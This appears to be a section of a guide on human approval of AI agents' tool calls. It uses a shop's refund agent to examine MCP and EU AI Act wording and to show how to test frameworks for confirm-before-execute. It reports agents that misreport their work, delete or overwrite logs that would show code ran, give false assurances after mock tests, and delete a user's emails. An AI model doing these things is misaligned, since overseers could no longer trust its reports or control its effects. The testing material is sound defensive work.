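A vendor may also say that its product follows a published standard, which can sound firmer than the vendor's own promises. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July 2026 rules for tools under the MCP standard, recommends always involving a person with "the ability to deny tool invocations". A call can be denied only before it runs, so this wording points to confirm-before-execute.

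Letting someone deny a call is a weaker safeguard than requiring someone to approve it. A framework that sends each refund after ten minutes unless a supervisor objects would meet the recommendation, even though nobody has to approve the refund.

The recommendation also isn't binding, because the sentence about the human uses "SHOULD". Technical standards commonly use "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for advice that a developer may set aside for a good reason. The Model Context Protocol doesn't require any particular way for users to interact with tools either. An application could therefore run every tool without asking and still follow the standard. This helps explain why Yao and colleagues found so many applications that could run destructive tools without enforced approval.

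Three other recommendations for applications differ in how clearly they fix the order:

- **Show a visible sign when a tool is invoked.** The user may see the sign while the call is already running.
- **Ask the user to confirm operations.** This presumably means beforehand, but the sentence doesn't say so.
- **Show the tool's inputs to the user before calling the server.** This fixes the order, but an application could show the inputs and send the call a moment later without waiting for an answer.

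The standard does have firm requirements in other areas. For example, servers must validate tool inputs and limit how often an application can call their tools. A buyer can therefore reasonably look for an "MCP-compliant" server, but compliance doesn't guarantee that anyone approves its calls.

The July 2026 rules also let a server respond to a call by asking for information it needs "before the tool call can be completed". The standard's example asks for a GitHub username, but a server could ask for confirmation the same way. The application has already sent the call by the time the server asks. The quoted wording doesn't specify whether the server has changed anything before asking, so the buyer has to find out from whoever runs the server.

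### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as some that companies use for hiring or for identifying people. It probably doesn't apply to a shop's refund agent, but it is a useful example because it includes a general power to intervene and, for a few systems, a strict rule about which actions must wait for human confirmation.

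Under the general rule in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Someone can disregard a recommendation before anybody acts on it, but reversing an output suggests that it may already have had an effect. The rule requires that people be able to step in, but doesn't say they must approve each output first.

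One of the Act's recitals, the notes that explain its purpose, supports the same reading. The version published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya refers to helping people decide "if, when and how to intervene". A company could plausibly satisfy that by having someone watch the system and step in when something looks wrong.

The article is much stricter about certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. An organisation may not take any action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Their check comes after the system produces the match but before anyone acts on it. Like the review of a pull request, it could accurately be labelled "before" or "after", but the Act avoids this ambiguity by specifying that any action or decision based on the match must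 wait for the check.

The rule also means that if nobody answers, no action may follow, because both confirmations are required. The same recital allows the two people to come from one organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, there is an exception where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. Anyone claiming that "two people confirm every match" would need to state whether that exception applies.

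These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to later dates. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. If a vendor says today that its product "meets Article 14", a buyer should ask whether that means people can stop the system or must confirm its results.

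### Writing a guarantee that fixes the order

A guarantee is clear enough if a reader can use it to work out what would happen to the $300 refund. For confirm-before-execute, this template covers the necessary details:

> [Component] will not [event] for [calls] until [reviewer] has approved [details]. If the reviewer refuses, [result]. If nobody answers within [time], [result]. If the review system fails, [result]. This does not cover [exceptions].

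The component should be the part of the software that enforces the rule, so a vendor can't just name "the agent". The event should leave a record, as a request to the payment provider does. "Before execution" is too vague, since it could mean before the framework dispatches the call, before the provider receives it or before the bank pays the customer.

Suppose a vendor offers the shop this promise:

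> All refunds are subject to human review, and guardrails block suspicious payments.

This would be true if a supervisor glanced at a list each evening and a guardrail raised an error three seconds after the money had gone. To rewrite it, the vendor has to fill in the details:

| What to state | The refund agent |
| --- | --- |
| Which calls | Refunds over $50 |
| Which reviewer | A supervisor on duty |
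| Before which event | Before the refund service contacts the payment provider |
| After a refusal | No money moves, and the agent needs a new approval for any new request |
| If nobody answers | The service refuses the refund after four hours and passes the case to a member of staff |
| If the review system fails | The service refuses every refund over $50 |
| What is exempt | Refunds of $50 or less, and refunds that staff make on the payment provider's website |

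The guarantee then reads:

> The refund service will not contact the payment provider about a refund over $50 until a supervisor on duty has approved the order number, the item and the amount. If the supervisor refuses, no money moves, and any new request needs its own approval. If nobody answers within four hours, the service refuses the refund and passes the case to a member of staff. If the approval system fails, the service refuses every refund over $50. This does not cover refunds of $50 or less, or refunds that staff make on the payment provider's website.

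The small refunds need a separate guarantee, because the shop has chosen to review them after they go out:

> The service sends refunds of $50 or less without approval, up to a total of $500 a day, and refuses any that would exceed that total. A supervisor compares the day's small refunds with the orders by 8 p.m. If a refund is too large, the supervisor asks the customer to return the difference, which the shop may not recover. If nobody has finished the check by 8 p.m., or the record of refunds is unavailable, the service stops sending small refunds until a supervisor finishes the check.

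The new wording is a weaker promise than the old one. It makes clear that most small refunds go out before anyone looks at them, and that the shop may lose money on some. But the shop can use it to work out what would happen in particular cases. The $300 refund would wait for a supervisor. If the agent requested $45 for the $40 lamp, the money would go out and the supervisor would have until 8 p.m. to find the extra $5.

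The guarantee doesn't cover whether the supervisor will notice the wrong amount. To claim that the supervisor will, the vendor needs evidence of how many wrong refunds its reviewers catch.

Some vendors will struggle to fill in every part of the template. A vendor that can't say what happens when nobody answers a confirmation request may never have decided, in which case the framework's default applies.

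## Testing which ordering a system implements

A vendor can fill in the whole guarantee template and still be wrong about its own product. The shop can check by replacing the refund tool with a copy that records each call but pays nobody, then watching the record while a supervisor delays, refuses or changes an approval.

### Recording the effect

The test needs four things:

1. **A copy of the tool.** It has the same name, arguments and approval settings as `issue_refund`, but instead of contacting the payment provider it adds the order number, the amount and the time to a log.
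2. **A log the agent can't edit.** The log should also sit outside the framework, so that it survives a restart.
3. **The decisions in the same log.** Clocks on two computers can disagree, but the order of the lines in one log shows whether the refund or the approval came first.
4. **A scripted model.** A short program stands in for the model and always requests the same refund. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks without a real model, because the framework decides whether a call waits.

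The copy should not be labeled read-only, even though it is harmless. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a common design in which read-only calls start before the model has finished its reply, while calls that change something wait. The system could therefore handle a copy labeled read-only differently from the real refund tool.

Agents often misreport what they did, so their own account can't replace the log. A file they can change or delete can't replace it either. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), some agents deleted or overwrote the file that would have shown that certain code had run.

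The framework's records can also mislead. In Khan's *Resume Means Resume* (2026), CrewAI 1.15.2 restored a run after a crash and repeated a step it had already completed. The run's saved state held the value expected if the step had run once, and only a separate count of effects showed that the step had run twice.

### What each ordering predicts

In each test below, the scripted model requests a $300 refund. In the last test, it requests refunds on orders A and B in the same reply.

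| What the tester does | Log under confirm-before-execute | Log under confirm-after-execute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives no answer | No refund | $300, before any answer |
| Rejects the refund | No refund | $300, perhaps followed by a reversal |
| Approves the refund | $300 once, after the approval | $300 once, before the approval |
| Changes $300 to $40 | $40 once, after the change | $300, perhaps followed by a correction |
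| Lets the request expire | No refund | $300, before the deadline |
| Restarts the system during the wait, then approves | $300 once, after the approval | $300 once, before the restart |
| Approves A and rejects B | A only, after its approval | A and B, before either answer |

The clearest way to tell the two orderings apart is to leave the approval request unanswered. If the $300 refund appears in the log while the request is pending, the system didn't wait for approval, whatever the approval screen looks like. An empty log is weaker evidence that the system waits, because a broken tool would also leave the log empty. The tester should then approve the request and check that the refund appears.

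After a rejection, the tester should count the refunds in the log instead of checking the final balance. A system that sends $300 and then recovers it ends with the same balance as one that never sent it.

The expiry test catches systems that treat silence as approval, but only if the tester waits past the time limit. Leaving the log running after a timeout is also useful, because in three of the six frameworks Khan tested, a tool's effect could still occur after the calling program received a timeout error.

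For the restart test, the tester should kill the program abruptly, as a crash would. Two refunds in the log mean resuming repeated the call, and no refund after an approval means the restart lost it.

A related test is to send one approval from two copies of the application at once. In *Resume Means Resume*, a second answer to a LangGraph approval request had no effect if it arrived after the first. But in 36 of 40 test settings, when several processes answered simultaneously, the approved action ran once for each process. A shop that runs its application on two servers could therefore pay a refund twice.

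Testing staged execution requires two logs, one of changes to the shop's own books and one of requests to the payment provider. A system that stages refunds correctly adds a pending entry to the books before the refund is approved or rejected, but contacts the provider only after approval. A tester who logged only the books would mistake this for confirm-after-execute.

### The smallest version

Agno's *Deterministic approval flow for a side-effecting tool* is a complete test of this kind in one short file. Its scripted model issues a call to a report-publishing tool, which adds the report's title to a list when it runs. The program stops with an error unless a rejected call leaves the list empty and an approved call adds exactly one title.

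Here is the same test adapted for refunds. `ScriptedModel` stands for a small class that requests a $300 refund and then ends the conversation.

```python
refunds = []

@tool(requires_confirmation=True)
def issue_refund(order_id: int, amount: int) -> str:
    refunds.append((order_id, amount))
    return "Refund recorded."

def try_refund(approved):
    agent = Agent(model=ScriptedModel(), tools=[issue_refund], db=InMemoryDb())
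    run = agent.run("The lamp in order 123 arrived broken.")
    assert run.is_paused and refunds == []
    for request in run.active_requirements:
        if approved:
            request.confirm()
        else:
            request.reject("Refund only the lamp.")
    agent.continue_run(run_id=run.run_id, requirements=run.requirements)

try_refund(approved=False)
assert refunds == []

try_refund(approved=True)
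assert refunds == [(123, 300)]
```

During the pause, Agno's version of this test checks only that the framework reports a pause, and it checks `refunds` after the run has finished. The version here adds a check that `refunds` is still empty during the pause.

If the developer deleted `requires_confirmation=True`, the refund would run without a pause and the first assertion would fail, so the test is an easy way to catch someone removing the gate by accident. It doesn't cover restarts, since the list disappears when the program stops, and it makes only one call at a time.

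A test with a stand-in can also make the shop overconfident. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tried a plugin with a mock client and then assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Before relying on the gate, the shop should repeat the main tests with its real refund tool, using the payment provider's test mode if there is one.

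### Two calls in the same reply

Many gates that correctly hold a single call let another action run when the model makes two calls. Khan paired an action that required approval with one that didn't. In all five frameworks that offered approval before execution, the ungated action ran while the gated one was waiting. The frameworks were LangGraph's Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

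Khan then generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to see when this happens. All 577 effects scheduled for the same step as the gate ran during the pause. None of the 363 effects that depended on the gate did, nor did any of the 331 scheduled for later steps on other branches. Putting the email after the refund in the workflow is therefore enough to make the email wait.

Whether this is a fault is debatable. The developer didn't ask the framework to hold the second action, and Khan describes the problem as a mismatch with what operators expect.

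A tester can use a scripted model to produce two calls every time, because real models don't produce this pattern often enough to wait for it. In Khan's experiments with live models, 215 of 1,200 runs let an action through during a pause, but on ordinary customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time. The shop should test two refunds that both need approval, and then a refund that needs approval alongside an email that doesn't.

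### Testing again after ordinary changes

A system that passes these tests can later fail them even if nobody changes its code. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied frameworks that combine a policy check with a person's approval in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*. In DeepSeek Harness, switching the policy plugin from observing to enforcing moved it behind the approval plugin. A person then approved an edit that the policy prohibited, and the edit ran without the policy check.

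OpenCode, a coding agent, failed after someone saved a rule that allowed edits. Its policy reviewer checked only requests that still needed a person's approval, so it skipped the edits covered by the new rule. In both cases the plugins stayed active. A team should therefore repeat at least the "no answer" and "reject" tests after an update, a settings change or a click on "always allow".

Xia and colleagues also point out that a missing effect doesn't show which control prevented it. If the shop's refund service rejects everything over $250, a $300 test refund will never appear in the log, even if the approval gate is missing. The approval test reveals this, because the refund still won't appear after the supervisor approves it.

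### Stopping refused work and finishing approved work

A gate that never lets anything through would pass every rejection test. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, published in November, therefore measure two obligations:

- **Refusal safety:** no refused effect may happen after the decision, even if the system later reverses it.
- **Authorization completeness:** every approved action must finish within a set number of turns, as long as the approval still stands, the action is still possible and its conditions still hold.

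They used two artificial agents to show why it matters to measure both refused effects avoided and approved tasks completed. One agent did nothing, so it avoided all 100 refused effects but completed none of the 100 approved tasks. The other did everything, so it completed all the approved tasks but also caused all the refused effects.

The researchers checked changes in the underlying data instead of asking a model to judge the outcome. They tested models, frameworks and published workflows separately.

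| What they tested | Refused effects that happened | Approved work left undone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three models, 100 retail cases each | 0 of 300 | 7 of 300 |
| Google ADK 2.14.0, two approvals in one combined reply | | One of two cancellations, in all three tasks |
| CrewAI 1.15.37, resumed after a pause | 0 of 672 | 336 of 672 |
| n8n 2.43.5, published workflows | 4 of 59 | |

The retail cases came from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Each model ran every case twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96 of its 100 approved cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100.

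In this part of the study, no software stopped a refused call, so the 0 of 300 result shows that the models complied with refusals they had read. It is not evidence about approval gates. Summer Yue's email agent also complied for weeks before it deleted her messages.

Some of the seven unfinished cases were clear mistakes. One agent had approval to cancel two orders but cancelled only one and asked again about the other. In another case, the agent found a price difference in an exchange and asked the customer to confirm it, which may have been right. In another 3,300 runs with approvals, the models left 68 unfinished, or about 2%.

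In the Google ADK test, each of three tasks needed two cancellations, and the tester approved both. ADK carried out only one cancellation when a single reply contained both approvals. It carried out both when each approval had its own reply, whether the replies arrived together or one after the other. An application using the tested version can avoid the problem by sending each approval in its own reply.

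CrewAI recorded the approvals but never rescheduled the approved step after some pauses, which occurred where parallel branches joined or where the flow chose its next route. For the shop, this fault would leave a customer waiting for a refund that the records show as approved. Repairing the scheduling allowed all 672 approved actions to complete.

Deng and colleagues approved four bank transfers in Agno 3.1.12 on the condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment used up part of the money before the run resumed, but Agno still made all four transfers. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that LangChain and OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, also run approved calls without rereading the approval or outside state.

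In another Agno test, the customer approved a transfer, then sent a new message withdrawing that approval and approving a different transfer. Agno made the first transfer before it processed the message. A shop should test both situations by changing the order's refund history during the wait and by withdrawing an approval before the run resumes.

n8n links online services into automated workflows, which users can publish for others to copy. Of 59 published workflows, 55 stopped after a rejection and four carried on. Three of those four never checked the answer, so they sent a customer a reply, queued a video for production and published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path but wrote "Approved" in the status field.

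All four workflows would have passed an inspection that only looked for an approval step, so reading a workflow's diagram is not enough. The tester has to press "reject" and see what happens.

### From test cases to deployed systems

These results show that particular versions have reproducible failures, but not how common those failures are in use. Deng and colleagues chose retail cases for their high risk of failure. They also picked 100 n8n workflows, from a collection of 5,606, whose approval paths looked clear enough to interpret. They dropped 33 that didn't finish, two that failed even when approved and six that weren't comparable.

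The four failures are 6.8% of the remaining 59, but the share of working n8n systems that ignore rejections may be different, because a published workflow may have no users, or its users may have fixed it. Similarly, 336 out of 672 doesn't mean that CrewAI loses half of all approvals. The researchers repeated 42 proposed actions under different conditions, and the fault appeared whenever the conditions triggered it.

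A pass also applies only to the version, settings and sequence of events tested. Deng and colleagues replayed the models' calls through LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and both frameworks completed every valid approval. But Khan found that both let a second action run during a pause.

### How much a clean result proves

If the shop rejects 100 test refunds and none goes out, the true failure rate could still be above zero, because a system that fails occasionally can pass 100 tests by luck. A confidence bound estimates how high the rate could plausibly be.

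The Wilson method finds the highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with the result. With no failures in *n* tests, the observed rate is 0, and *p* can be at most 1.96 standard errors away from it for 95% confidence:

*p* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 1.96² ÷ (*n* + 1.96²) = 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

For 100 tests, the bound is 3.84 ÷ 103.84, or 3.7%, the figure Deng and colleagues give for each model. For 300 tests, it is 3.84 ÷ 303.84, or 1.3%. If the shop's supervisors reject ten refunds a week, then at a failure rate of 3.7%, one rejected refund would go through about every three weeks.

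Detecting rare failures takes far more tests. A system that wrongly sends 1% of rejected refunds would still pass 100 tests in a row about 37% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that getting this chance below 5% takes 299 tests. For a failure rate of 0.1%, it takes almost 3,000.

All these figures assume that the tests are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict another. Repeated runs of one task aren't independent, because they share the same request, tools and settings. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small model attempted 128 coding tasks eight times each. It failed 83 of them every time and solved 10 every time, so for nearly three quarters of the tasks, the last seven runs only repeated the result of the first.

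Kaur uses a standard correction called the design effect. For *m* runs of each task with a correlation of *ρ* between them, it divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Suppose the shop runs 30 different cases ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 5.5, so the 300 runs count as about 55 independent tests, and the bound rises from 1.3% to roughly 6.6%. If repeats always agree, the 300 runs count as only 30 tests, and the bound is 11.4%. Kaur notes that using the corrected number in a formula like this one is only an approximation.

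The 300 rejections in Deng and colleagues' study have the same problem because all three models faced the same 100 cases, so the 1.3% bound is probably too low for the models taken together. Even a correct bound would apply only to cases like those in the test.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show what extra runs can and can't improve. Suppose a tester runs *M* cases *N* times each and averages the success rates. The variance of that average, a measure of its uncertainty, is:

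(*B* + *W* ÷ *N*) ÷ *M*

*B* is the variation in true success rates between cases, and *W* is the average random variation within a case. Running the same cases more times reduces only the *W* term, while adding cases reduces both terms.

If the shop has time for 300 tests, it would usually learn more from 300 different combinations of orders, amounts, tools and customer messages than from 30 combinations run ten times each. Repeats are more useful when the outcome depends on timing, such as when a guardrail runs in parallel with the agent or two servers answer the same approval. If the model is scripted and timing doesn't affect the outcome, repeating a rejection test will almost certainly give the same result.
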